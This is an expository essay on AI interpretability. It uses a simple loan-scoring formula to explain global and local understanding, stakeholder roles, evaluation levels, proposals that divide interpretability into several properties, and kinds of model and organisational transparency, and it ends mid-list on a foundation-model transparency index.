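# Interpretability as several properties, and the separate problem of justifying confidence in a model's results

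## What an interpretable model is and who needs one

In artificial intelligence, interpretability is an umbrella term for whatever lets people understand, check or answer for a model. People who ask for it may want to inspect the model and the data behind it (transparency), get a reason for one of its outputs (explainability), see evidence of what it does and whether it does its job (functionality), be assured that it does not treat some people worse without justification (fairness), or know who must answer for its use (accountability). Someone who has learned how a model reached an output still has to find out whether the output is correct.

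Mittelstadt notes in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that the field has no broadly agreed definitions of its terms. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) blame much of the confusion on writers who treat explainability, understandability and interpretability as synonyms. Some definitions focus on a model's inner workings. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, defines interpretability as the degree to which humans can understand those workings, including why the model produced a particular output. This definition covers inspection and explanation, but not fairness or who is accountable for a decision.

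### Models, parameters and a small loan example

A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, such as a prediction, a classification or a piece of text. Most current models get their behavior from data. A developer chooses the general form of the calculation but leaves certain numbers in it, called parameters, unset. Training then adjusts the parameters repeatedly until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, developers therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The gap between what developers specify and what the model learns is widest for neural networks, the layered models behind current chatbots, which can have billions of parameters.

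Credit scoring offers a case small enough to print on one line. Suppose a lender computes, for each applicant:

score = 40 + 0.5 × income in thousands − 2 × missed payments

The lender approves anyone who scores 60 or more. The inputs are income and the number of missed payments, the parameters are 40, 0.5 and −2, and the output is the score. An applicant with an income of 50 thousand and four missed payments scores 40 + 25 − 8 = 57, so the lender refuses the loan. The average applicant has an income of 60 thousand and one missed payment, and scores 40 + 30 − 2 = 68.

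Real scorecards use more inputs but work in much the same way. The FDIC, a US bank regulator, describes how developers build them in *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of its examination manual for credit card lending. The developer normally collects at least 1,000 past accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 rejected applications. The developer then narrows what may be hundreds of candidate characteristics to a much smaller group that best predicts repayment, and assigns points to each possible answer. The lender adds up an applicant's points, and management sets the cut-off by weighing the revenue from approving more people against the extra losses.

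A manager chose the 60 in the example, whereas training on the records of past borrowers produced the 40, 0.5 and −2. The model outputs the score of 57, and the lender uses that score to refuse the application. The 57 is not a probability of default. According to the FDIC, most scores only rank applicants by risk, and a lender has to look at how past borrowers with each score repaid to attach odds to it.

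### Understanding a model and understanding one output

Understanding the loan model as a whole, which researchers call global understanding, means knowing how it scores any applicant. The model subtracts two points for each missed payment and adds half a point for each thousand of income, so one missed payment cancels out four thousand of income. Local understanding means knowing how the model produced one output, such as the score of 57 for an applicant with an income of 50 thousand and four missed payments. Because the formula is so short, anyone with a global understanding of it can explain a single score by arithmetic.

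With larger models, someone can understand how the model works in general without understanding a particular output. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), a paper on credit scoring, describes a model that gives income half of the weight in general, while credit history decides one particular case. An applicant in that case who heard only the general description would misunderstand the refusal. Someone can also understand an output without understanding the model. Mittelstadt counts a single output as interpretable if someone can explain one or more aspects of the model that led to it, such as one critical input value, even when the rest of the calculation stays obscure.

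Some models fall in between. In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, Molnar (2025) sorts them by how much of the model a person can take in. A regression (a weighted sum like the loan formula) with hundreds of inputs is too big to hold in mind, but a reader can still interpret any one of its weights. A decision tree, which works like a flowchart of questions, may be too large to take in whole, but the path one applicant takes through it can be short. Molnar would call only the simplest models, if any, "entirely interpretable", such as a weighted sum with very few inputs or a very short tree.

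### Readable models and opaque ones

The loan formula is easy to read because its developer restricted its form before training. Training could only determine how much to add or subtract for each input. Molnar calls this interpretability by design, meaning that the training algorithm searches only among models that people can read.

The lender might find that a less restricted model predicts default better. A common candidate is a gradient-boosted ensemble, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each trained to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. The lender could print every question in every tree, but a loan officer still could not follow an application through several hundred trees to a score. Neural networks are even harder to follow, since a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications. Models like these are opaque, meaning that people cannot follow the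 route from input to output even when they can see the parameters.

Secrecy is a separate obstacle from complexity, although Mittelstadt notes that the term "black box" covers both. A lender could keep even the simple three-parameter formula secret from its applicants. Disclosing the formula would solve their problem, but disclosing a model made of several hundred trees would do little to help someone understand it.

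People usually explain an opaque model after training, using a method separate from the model's own computation. The result is called a post hoc explanation. Some methods vary the inputs, record how the outputs change and summarize the pattern, without examining the inside of the model. Others fit a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one, either for all inputs or only for inputs close to one applicant's. People in the field often call this second model an "explanation," which Mittelstadt finds confusing, since it is better thought of as a tool for deriving statements about the original. Those statements are only as good as the imitation. The loan formula does not raise this worry, because its explanation is the calculation itself.

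The difference matters to lenders because the law requires them to explain some decisions. The Reserve Bank of India requires a lender that rejects a loan application to give the main reasons in writing, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) raises the question of what a bank could write if its model consists of several hundred decision trees. The bank would have no single weight to cite. It could report the input ranked highest by a local approximation of the model, the change that would have reversed the decision, or a sentence that a loan officer writes afterwards. These might not agree. US law also sets requirements for explaining certain credit decisions, and financial institutions there commonly use post hoc methods, according to *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026).

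The boundary between readable and opaque models is not sharp. Molnar points out that a boosted ensemble of trees becomes something close to a simple point score if each tree splits the data only once. Logistic regression is a standard readable model for yes-or-no outcomes, but working out what its weights mean for a probability takes some further calculation.

### Who asks about the refusal

Not every model needs to be interpretable. Mittelstadt acknowledges that how a model reached its output may not matter where errors do little harm or where predictive performance is the only concern. But if the output leads to a refused loan, several people have reason to ask how the model reached it.

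Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* that the useful question about a system is to whom it is interpretable. They define six roles people can have in relation to a machine learning system and work through scenarios that include a loan application. The table applies their roles to the case of the applicant who scored 57.

| Role | Who holds it in the loan case | What this person would ask about the refusal |
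|---|---|---|
| Creator: builds or owns the system | The lender's developers, or an outside firm | Did the model misjudge this applicant, and would other parameters predict repayment better? |
| Operator: enters the inputs and receives the outputs | Customer-facing staff | Are 50 thousand and four missed payments the right figures, and what should I pass on? |
| Executor: makes the decision | Senior staff who fixed the lending rule | Is it a good decision to refuse people who score 57? |
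| Decision subject: lives with the decision | The applicant | Why did the lender refuse me, and how can I challenge or change that? |
| Data subject: supplied personal data for training | Earlier applicants, and others whose data the lender obtained | What did my record contribute to a stranger's score? |
| Examiner: audits or investigates the system | Staff of the financial regulator or ombudsman | Did the refusal follow the rules, and can the lender reproduce it? |

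The sum 40 + 25 − 8 gives the operator much of what they need, because they can check both figures against the application form. It is much less useful to the creator, who has to compare scores with what borrowers later did. The executor's question is partly about the cut-off, which is not in the formula. The FDIC notes that some banks have a person review applications that score within a set band, and an executor at such a bank would want to know whether that band should include 57.

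Data subjects are easy to forget because they may not know that the lender used their records. If one of them asks the lender to delete a repayment history, the deletion takes effect at once in a model that scores people by looking up the most similar past cases. But a neural network's parameters stay the same until someone retrains it, as Tomsett and colleagues observe. The numbers in the loan formula (40, 0.5 and −2) also stay the same until the lender refits it. Information about the data and the model helps data subjects more than explanations of outputs, which are no use to them because they don't normally see the outputs.

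Examiners often review a decision long after it was made. An ombudsman investigating a loan refusal from last year needs the lender to have stored the output and its explanation, or to be able to regenerate exactly the explanation it would have given then. The ombudsman may also want to try altered applications on the model as it was at the time. This is simple for a model with three parameters but can take a lot of resources for one that keeps updating.

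These people's aims can also conflict. The applicant wants to know how to get a better score, but the lender worries that applicants will game a system they understand too well. For example, an applicant who knows that each thousand of income adds half a point can work out how many points overstating their income would add.

One person can hold several roles, and who holds which depends on how the lender organizes its work. For Tomsett and colleagues, the employee who deals with the applicant only communicates a decision whose logic senior staff fixed earlier. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya and colleagues, 2019) presents a credit demonstration from an IBM toolkit in which the loan officer makes the final decision, and so is both operator and executor. The toolkit shows this officer past customers with similar profiles and how they repaid. The follow-up paper, *AI Explainability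 360* (2021), describes the demonstration's other two users as a data scientist, who gets a readable model of the overall behavior, and a bank customer, who gets a justification of one result.

Tomsett and colleagues drew the six roles from discussions of example scenarios and earlier literature, and they call their scheme a first draft. Zednik (2019) reaches a similar view in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, which uses the vision scientist David Marr's account of how to explain a computing system to match different people involved with a model to questions about what it does, why, how, and where in the system this happens. There is also some evidence that current methods best serve people with machine learning experience. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* reports empirical results in which people without that experience found the outputs of explanation tools alien.

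Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that roles are too coarse for describing people, because a role combines what a person knows with what the person needs. An auditor may want the same input-by-input detail as a developer without having a developer's training. They therefore describe knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge can be formal (theory), instrumental (practice with tools) or personal (lived experience), and it can concern machine learning, the subject matter of the data, or the surrounding society. Of the 58 papers on interpretability they coded, 23 mentioned people with instrumental knowledge of machine learning, while 2 mentioned personal knowledge of it.

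Suresh and colleagues divide needs into long-term goals (understanding a model and trusting it), seven more immediate objectives, such as debugging a model or contesting a decision, and the concrete tasks that serve those objectives. By this account, a lawyer, a judge or an activist might want to contest the loan refusal, not just the applicant. An explanation that covers only the parameters and the training data may also be incomplete, as in their example of a loan system whose data reflect redlining, the practice of denying credit to whole neighborhoods, often along racial lines. The same task can also serve people on opposite sides of a decision. The executor needs to judge how reliable the prediction is before acting on the 57, and so does the applicant who wants to show that the lender should not have relied on it.

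## Proposals that divide interpretability into several properties

The applicant, the developer and the auditor want different things from the loan model, and they may mean different things when they call a model interpretable. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) argue in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* that there is no consensus on what the word means because several distinct communities have a stake in it. Other researchers have responded by dividing up the concept. Some sort people's reasons for wanting an interpretable model, while others sort the ways of testing an explanation, the errors it can contain, or the meanings that one word has in different professions.

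### Reasons for wanting an interpretation

The standard test of a model compares its predictions with the correct answers on examples held back from training. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reasons that anyone who also asks for an interpretation must want something this test does not measure. He finds five such motives in the literature: people want to trust a model, get clues about causes, know whether the model will hold up in new conditions, learn more from it than its output alone, and make sure that decisions are fair and ethical.

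Lipton distinguishes these motives from the properties of models that might serve them. He sorts the properties into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post hoc explanation, which covers what else people can learn from it. A model can have one of these properties without serving the motive for wanting it. For example, FICO, a US credit-scoring company, cited interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression. But borrowers can improve their debt ratio, one of the model's inputs, by asking for higher credit limits without spending more. This doesn't make them more able to repay, so the model's predictions may get worse even if the model is easy to read.

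Lipton points out that if trust means only confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves trust and an interpretation would serve no purpose.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to put something in terms a human can understand, and they treat it mainly as a way of checking other goals, such as safety, fairness and reliability. They argue that people need explanations when the problem a model should solve cannot be fully specified, which they call incompleteness and distinguish from uncertainty. A lender with few records of young borrowers is uncertain how often they default, but can calculate a margin of error. If the lender also wants to be fair but cannot list every way of being unfair, its problem is incomplete, and no margin of error covers what the list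 leaves out. An explanation might help someone notice the gap, for example by drawing attention to an input nobody had thought to worry about.

Explanations therefore matter less once people can specify a goal. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that researchers on fairness and privacy have formalized their criteria and then done rigorous work without needing interpretability. They also say that aircraft collision avoidance needs no explanations despite the high stakes, because engineers have studied the problem well and validated the systems in real use.

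### Three ways to test an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim complain that researchers mostly judged interpretability by the standard "you'll know it when you see it." They propose three levels of evaluation, which differ in whether people take part and how closely the task resembles the real one.

An application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation tool while specialists do their actual job. For a lending tool, a researcher would have loan officers decide on applications with and without it, and count the errors they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest using explanations written by people as a baseline. This kind of study measures how well the tool serves its purpose, but it takes a lot of time and expert labor.

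A human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that lay people can do. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or name a change to the input that would alter the output. These tasks measure whether people understand the model, not whether the model is right. Someone who understands the loan formula will predict a score of 57 for the applicant with four missed payments, whether or not that applicant would have repaid.

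A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher compares models on a measurable stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of inputs they use. These evaluations are inexpensive, but Doshi-Velez and Kim think they are most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the stand-in reflects something real. The loan formula would score very well on number of inputs because it has only two, but that score isn't evidence that loan officers make better decisions with it.

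### Errors about borrowers and errors about the model

*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) sets three requirements for a good interpretation. The model must have predictive accuracy, meaning it fits the real relationships in the data. The interpretation must have descriptive accuracy, meaning it correctly captures what the model has learned. The interpretation must also be relevant, meaning it gives a particular audience insight into a problem they have chosen.

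The statement "each missed payment lowers the score by two points" has perfect descriptive accuracy because it comes directly from the loan formula. If missed payments hardly predict default among the lender's current applicants, the statement still describes the model correctly but is misleading about borrowers. Conversely, an ensemble of several hundred trees may predict default very well while a simple approximation of it misidentifies which inputs mattered.

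Murdoch and colleagues say the two kinds of accuracy often conflict. A developer who restricts a model to a simple form gets high descriptive accuracy, but may lose predictive accuracy on complicated data. Post hoc methods don't change the predictions, but they often describe the model imperfectly. Which accuracy to favor depends partly on the audience, and someone auditing a model for fairness may care more about descriptive accuracy. Murdoch and colleagues also warn against interpreting weights that change when the data change slightly. If the lender refitted the formula without a few hundred borrowers and the −2 became −0.5, the lender should not treat the −2 as a finding about borrowers.

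Murdoch and colleagues define "interpretable machine learning" as using models to extract knowledge about relationships in the data. Beisbart and Räz (2022) point out in *Philosophy of science at sea* that this aim differs, at least at first sight, from understanding how a model operates.

### Wider and narrower vocabularies

Chakraborty, Tomsett and colleagues (2017) write in the abstract of *Interpretability of Deep Learning Models* that interpretability is "not a monolithic notion." They reason that people have different levels of understanding, which makes interpretations subjective, so "a multitude of dimensions" must make up interpretability. The abstract does not name these dimensions. Preece (2018), one of the co-authors, observed in *Asking 'Why' in AI* that nobody yet seemed to have a comprehensive typology of the criteria that interpretability helps people check.

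Erasmus and colleagues instead give interpretability a single narrow meaning. They hold that the outputs of neural networks already have explanations, such as a causal account of the calculations that led to them. More calculations make such an account harder to understand, but it is still an explanation. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that people understand better. The result can be total or partial, global or local, and exact or approximate. Beisbart and Räz find this distinction between explanation and interpretation rather stipulative. They argue that computer scientists who work on interpretability want to understand a model and its behavior, and do not normally start with an explanation that they want to interpret.

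Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, tried to find a vocabulary that the technical and social sciences could share. They cite six papers that equate "interpretable" with "explainable" and eight that separate the two. Their project covered eight fields, including law, sociology, healthcare and machine learning, and invited 18 experts to an online meeting in April 2021. "Transparent" was a particular source of confusion. In EU legislation it means giving people meaningful information about a system's logic, while developers use it to mean understanding the system's mechanics. They compare this to a car, where an engineer would think of pistons and a legislator would think of what the driver knows about starting, stopping and steering.

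One taxonomy defines an AI system as interpretable if someone can translate its working principles and outcomes into language people understand without affecting the system's validity. It relaxes this definition in some cases to allow approximations, and it includes separate entries for particular fields. The entry for sociology, for example, requires a relationship of trust between the human and the machine.

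Graziani and colleagues also mark which techniques can help with each of seven aims. A counterfactual explanation, for example, tells the refused applicant that an income of 56 thousand would have brought the score to 60. They mark this technique as useful for explainability, transparency, accountability and auditability, but not for robustness (giving consistent results when conditions change). They mark simple readable models as suitable for robustness too, which fits poorly with their statement elsewhere in the paper that understanding a model's behavior is not enough to achieve robustness.

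### Grading methods by the evidence behind them

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose grading interpretation methods in five tiers, whose initials spell TRUST. The lowest tier consists of the three requirements from Murdoch and colleagues, whose paper Yu co-authored. Each higher tier requires stronger independent evidence.

Sanchez and Yu demonstrate the tiers mainly on the iterative random forest, or iRF. An ordinary random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. An iRF trains a forest several times, each time favoring the inputs that mattered most in the previous round. It then looks for inputs that tend to appear on the same path through a tree and treats them as interacting. The loan formula contains no interactions, because it subtracts two points for a missed payment at any income, but a forest could still pick up a pattern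 in which missed payments matter only below a certain income. To filter out such chance patterns, iRF repeats the search on resampled data and keeps only the combinations that reliably reappear.

Biologists have used iRF and its variants to study gene regulation in fruit fly embryos, the splicing of RNA in human cells, and the genetics of a disease that thickens the heart muscle. The table lists the evidence from these studies alongside each tier's requirements.

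| Tier | What Sanchez and Yu ask for | Evidence for iRF | Their rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Task-aligned foundations | The model predicts well, including for key subgroups, and the interpretation is faithful to it and useful to its audience | Scored 0.51 on splicing, against 0.44 for ordinary random forests; matched them on fruit flies | Robust |
| 2. Rigorous epistemic grounding | Independent experts can check the results, with safeguards against being too easily persuaded | Blinded expert review in the heart study; comparison with published findings in the fruit fly study | Partial |
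| 3. Unifying semantic understanding | Similar inputs give similar interpretations, and different professions read them the same way | Keeps only stable combinations and states them as simple rules about familiar variables | Robust |
| 4. Scope transferability | The method works on dozens of varied tasks, and on cases where researchers know the right answer | Three biological settings, plus simulations | Partial |
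| 5. Targeted prospective validation | Someone acts on the interpretation in a new experiment or trial, and the result bears it out | Lab experiments confirmed 4 of 5 suggestions in the heart study | Robust |

The splicing scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, a measure of how well a model finds the positive cases without labeling negative cases as positive. A perfect model would score 1.

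The expert review in the heart study is a good example of the safeguards in Tier 2. Cardiovascular biologists did a blinded assessment of the genes and gene pairs that the method had suggested, with mid-ranked and random pairs as controls. The blinding and controls matter because an expert can often think of a plausible story for a result after seeing it. If the biologists had found the random pairs just as convincing, their approval of the method's suggestions would have meant little. The other two studies had no such review.

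These results are encouraging for iRF, but they are weaker evidence for the grading scheme. Yu helped develop iRF, and Sanchez and Yu say that its development inspired the core principles of TRUST, so one would expect iRF to do well under the scheme. They also count towards Tier 5 the fruit fly study's finding that experiments in the literature supported 80% of 20 prioritized interactions, which is a check against existing knowledge rather than a new experiment. The heart study did include new experiments, but four successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate from about 28% to 99%. Still, the method searched more than a billion candidate combinations, so luck is an unlikely explanation unless real interactions are common.

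Sanchez and Yu rate three other methods more briefly, and none of them gets above "partial" on the first four tiers. One of them, generative causal testing, uses a model of brain activity to guess which ideas activate a given brain region. It then generates stories about those ideas and checks the guess by scanning people's brains as they take in the stories. Sanchez and Yu rate this method robust on Tier 5 even though it only partly meets Tiers 1 to 4, so the tiers are closer to five separate checks than to steps a method must complete in order.

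A lender could look for Tier 5 evidence too. Suppose an interpretation of its repayment records suggested that missed payments lead to default mainly among people with irregular incomes. The lender could offer flexible due dates to a random half of those borrowers and see whether fewer of them defaulted. But even a well-tested interpretation might not help someone contest a refusal. Sanchez and Yu argue that a faithful description of a model is irrelevant for that purpose if it leaves out the value judgments built into the system. The lender's cut-off of 60 is such a judgment, and an account of the score alone would not mention it.

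### Whether the five properties are dimensions

Transparency, explainability, functionality, fairness and accountability are best treated as a grouping of demands found across this literature. Lipton discusses transparency, post hoc explanation and fairness. Murdoch and colleagues discuss predictive accuracy, which belongs under functionality, and Graziani and colleagues include accountability. In *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, Williams, Cloete and colleagues list transparency, interpretability, explainability and accountability as aspirations that governments and other organizations have for AI. They add that these concepts remain fairly abstract.

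Calling the five "dimensions" suggests a comparison with length and width, which can vary independently and which anyone can measure. The loan model passes the independence test in several respects:

- If the lender publishes the formula, transparency goes up, but the scores stay exactly as accurate as before.
- If the lender keeps the formula secret and sends each applicant a correct and usable reason, it provides explainability with little transparency.
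- If the lender expands to a region where income says less about repayment, the model does its job less well but is just as easy to read.
- If two lenders use the same formula and only one has to justify its refusals to an ombudsman, they differ in accountability.

Other pairs are harder to separate. Accountability includes a duty to explain, so a lender that cannot explain an output cannot fully answer for it. Some fairness criteria compare error rates between groups, and the same errors also determine how well the model works. *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations* (2020) sets out to measure another such link, the effect of a model's predictive accuracy on the descriptive accuracy of its interpretations. "Dimension" is therefore acceptable as a loose term for properties that can vary separately, as long as nobody assumes that changing one does not affect the others.

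The properties also differ in how easily people can measure them. Functionality is the easiest, since a lender can compare scores with later repayments. People can measure fairness once they choose a criterion, though they disagree about which to choose. Explainability has the three levels of evaluation, and *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations* splits descriptive accuracy further into trueness and precision. Over many runs of an explanation method, trueness is how close the results come on average to what the model does, and precision is how little they vary. Transparency and accountability have no obvious unit, though an examiner can list what a lender has disclosed or check whether anyone has the power to penalize it.

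Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest looking for dimensions in data instead of choosing them in advance. They imagine a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method of interpretation, and in each cell a measure of how well people did the task with that method. A standard technique called matrix factorization then gives every task *i* and every method *j* a short list of numbers, *u* and *v*, chosen so that

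performance of method *j* on task *i* ≈ *u*ᵢ₁*v*ⱼ₁ + *u*ᵢ₂*v*ⱼ₂ + … + *u*ᵢₖ*v*ⱼₖ

Each of the *k* products corresponds to one hidden dimension. If two or three of them reproduced most of the table, they would have a better claim to be called dimensions than any list written without experiments. Researchers would still have to work out what the dimensions meant. Doshi-Velez and Kim guess that tasks will differ in how much time users have, how expert they are, whether they need to understand one output or the whole model, and where the problem is incomplete. They expect methods to differ in ways such as the kind and number of basic units in an explanation. Neither set of guesses includes fairness or accountability. Filling the table would be expensive because every cell requires an experiment in a real application.

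### Parts of interpretability or purposes it serves

Most of these authors would not call fairness a part of interpretability. Lipton treats it as a motive for interpretability, and Doshi-Velez and Kim treat it as one of the goals that interpretability helps to check. Graziani and colleagues similarly write that any technique offering interpretability or explainability can help to achieve accountability. Some definitions from outside computer science are broader. In Graziani and colleagues' taxonomy, the entry for EU law includes information about a system's significance and expected consequences, which go beyond the model.

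There is a good reason to treat fairness as a purpose of interpretability rather than one of its properties: fairness itself does not let people understand or check anything. A lender's model could treat everyone fairly without anyone being able to know it, and a person who fully understood the model could find that it was unfair. The demand for evidence of fairness does belong under interpretability, as does the demand for evidence that a model does its job.

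It seems reasonable to count accountability as both a purpose of interpretability and a means of achieving it. People want explanations partly so that they can hold a lender to account. But an ombudsman who can order the lender to disclose its formula and justify its cut-off also produces understanding that nobody outside the lender had before.

Transparency and explainability are the easiest to justify as parts of interpretability, because inspecting a model and getting a reason for its output are ways of understanding it. Grouping all five properties under one term is useful because people ask for all five when they ask for an interpretable model. But the shared term could also lead a lender to present an explanation as proof of fairness.

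### Krishnan's objection and the replies

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, doubts that the concept is worth dividing up. She argues that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can tell whether a technical feature, such as having few inputs, captures it. Part of the problem is that people who ask to understand an output may want to know its causes or its justification. Pedeferri (2021), summarizing the paper, quotes her comparison with a person who answers "why do you think that?" by describing how their neurons are firing.

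Krishnan also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to some other goal, and should pursue that goal directly. She writes that insisting on interpretability treats "one possible solution as the problem itself." Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, replies to this argument for three of the goals she discusses.

One goal is to be justified in believing an output. Krishnan points to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a sufficiently reliable process produced it, whether or not anyone can give reasons for it. Buijsman replies that a model can be reliable in general and still go wrong in a particular case. Software can flag an applicant who is unlike anyone in the training data, but it cannot determine whether the model has handled that applicant sensibly. Insight into how the model reached its output might reveal this. Buijsman admits that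 whether people spot more mistakes this way is partly an empirical question.

Another goal is to prevent discrimination. Krishnan thinks people can do this largely by examining a model's outcomes and training data. Buijsman mostly agrees, but adds that these checks may miss some problems that explanations could help to find.

The remaining goal is to combine a model's output with other evidence. Suppose a loan officer and a model both rate an applicant a poor risk. According to Krishnan, their agreement is stronger evidence if they used different information, and people can find out which information a model uses without following its calculations. Buijsman objects that knowing this is not enough when the two use the same information and disagree. Two people in that position would ask each other for reasons, and they could not tell from a list of the inputs each had used whose judgment to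 revise.

Other replies defend the concept more generally. Beisbart and Räz call Krishnan's conclusion "too quick." They argue that interpretability may be valuable in itself, and that even if it is only a means, it may be an all-purpose one, like money. Erasmus and colleagues find her claim that other solutions exist compelling, but they deny that it is a reason to stop defining interpretability, especially while so many writers confuse the terms. *EIS II*, a post on an online forum, uses Krishnan's argument to argue for broadening the concept instead of abandoning it. Under this broader concept, any insight that helps people learn or do what they want with a model counts as interpretability.

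Krishnan says that she has not made a decisive case for abandoning the concept. Her advice works best for goals that people can state and measure, which fits with what Doshi-Velez and Kim say about incompleteness. A lender that has settled on a criterion of fairness can test its model against that criterion without explaining individual scores. Her advice is harder to follow when nobody can say in advance what might go wrong, or when a person wants reasons. Buijsman mentions contestability as a further goal that explanations might serve, and an applicant who wants to dispute the score of 57 needs to know what it was based on.

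## Transparency and what can be inspected

Transparency of a model is separate from transparency of the organization that uses it. A model is transparent to the degree that people can inspect how it turns inputs into outputs, and an organization is transparent to the degree that outsiders can inspect how it built the model and how it uses the outputs. For example, a lender can publish its loan formula without saying who set the cut-off at 60 or where the records of past borrowers came from. Another lender can document all of this and still score its applicants with several hundred decision trees that nobody can follow.

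The difference matters for language models because companies make many choices that nobody could discover by inspecting the parameters. A company typically pays people to compare the model's answers, then trains the model towards the answers they prefer. Someone has to choose these people, set their guidelines and decide what happens when they disagree. Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, argue that existing frameworks cover information about models, data and procedures but neglect the organizational and institutional forces behind such decisions. They propose ways to study those forces, such as searching a company's documents for signs that market or professional norms guided its decisions. They illustrate their approach with one brief example, a tutoring system, so it is unclear how well it would work on a company that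 discloses little.

### Lipton's three kinds of model transparency

Lipton looks for transparency in the whole model, in its parts and in the algorithm that trained it.

A whole model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Calculating the score of 57 takes two multiplications, an addition and a subtraction. A language model with a standard design does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a person doing one operation per second would need about 440 years to produce a single token.

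A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The −2 in the loan formula is the number of points an applicant loses for each missed payment. If the lender added a "risk index" bought from a firm that keeps its calculation secret, the formula would still be short but would no longer be decomposable. People can read the words that go into a language model, but they can rarely say what a single parameter means.

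Lipton warns that even readable weights can mislead, because they depend on which other inputs the developer included. In his example, vaccination can appear to raise or lower flu risk depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Similarly, the 0.5 for income might shrink if the lender added savings to the formula.

Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data that nobody has collected yet. The lender could therefore refit its formula every month and know in advance that training would reach such a solution, though not that the new weights would predict well. Neural networks have no such guarantee. Lipton adds that humans have none of these three kinds of transparency.

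### The algorithm, the code and the run

The philosopher Kathleen Creel proposed another division of transparency in 2020, which Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang summarize in *Transparency as Answerability* (2026). Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowledge of what the program did on one occasion.

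For the loan model, functional transparency means knowing the formula and the cut-off. Structural transparency means knowing what the lender's software does with them. Suppose the software treats a blank payment record as zero missed payments. An applicant with an income of 50 thousand and no record on file would score 65 and get the loan, and nobody could learn this from the formula. Run transparency means knowing which figures the program used for this applicant on that day. If a clerk typed 4 missed payments instead of 1, the mistake lowered the score from 63 to 57 and caused the lender to refuse the loan.

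The code that runs a language model is often the easiest part to understand, but it reveals little about behavior that comes from the parameters. Anyone who has the parameters can record every intermediate number the network computes for a prompt. To reproduce the answer, they also need the settings of the random draw that picks each token, because the same prompt can otherwise produce different text. Functional transparency is mostly missing, because nobody can write down the algorithm the network learned.

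### What makes a simple model easy to understand

The loan formula does well on all of these counts, perhaps because it is simple, but Räz (2022) argues in *ML Interpretability* that simplicity is itself complicated. He asks what linear models, such as the loan formula, have in common with small decision trees, since researchers commonly regard both as highly interpretable. He considers only whether people can grasp which outputs go with which inputs, not whether the model is right about the world.

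Someone who learns how a missed payment changes one applicant's score in the loan formula knows how it changes everyone's. In a tree, the effect can differ between applicants. The tree might first check whether the applicant has missed more than three payments, and check income only if the answer is no. The fourth missed payment could then decide the case, while the fifth would change nothing. Studying the applicants in one branch wouldn't show how the tree treats those in another, so a reader has to see how it divides up all applicants before looking at any outputs.

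Räz finds no mathematical property that explains why linear models and small decision trees are both easy to understand. Linear functions are smooth, while small trees generally are not, and the only functions both can represent are constant ones, which give the same output for every input. He concludes that the two kinds of model are easy to understand in different ways. Multivariate adaptive regression splines combine both ways by adding up straight-line pieces that each apply to part of an input's range. This method penalizes both extra variables and extra splits, but Räz notes that no theory determines how much weight each should get.

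Both kinds of model also get harder to understand as they grow. A tree with no size limit can fit any finite dataset perfectly. A small tree can stay easy to understand even when the lender has hundreds of inputs on file, because a reader can ignore the inputs the tree doesn't use. These are conceptual points, and only experiments can show whether people make better use of simpler models.

### Measuring by size and by hand

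The simplest measure of a model's transparency is its size, such as the number of inputs, questions in a tree, or parameters in a network. But Lipton points out that a tree's size can grow much faster than the work needed to get one output from it. For example, a balanced tree with 1,023 questions uses only 10 of them for any one applicant. Lipton concludes that neither linear models nor trees are interpretable by nature, and that very large ones may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

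Researchers can measure simulatability more directly with a human-grounded test, recording how often people work out the right output by hand and how long they take. Whether a model passes depends on what counts as a reasonable time. Lipton accepts that this is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition keep the ambiguity within several orders of magnitude. That is precise enough to rule out a calculation that takes 440 years, but not to decide whether a formula with 30 inputs passes. The test also measures only whether people can do the calculation, since someone could calculate the 57 correctly without knowing what a missed payment is.

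### Scoring what companies disclose

Size and hand calculation are measures of models. For organizations, researchers count disclosures. The best-known count for AI developers covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products build. Its newest edition dates from December 2025. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, define 100 indicators, and a company gets a point for each one that its disclosures satisfy:

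- 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as the main sources of training data, the computing power and the energy used.
- 30 cover the model and its release, including its architecture, tests of its risks and whether its weights (the bulk of a neural network's parameters) are public.
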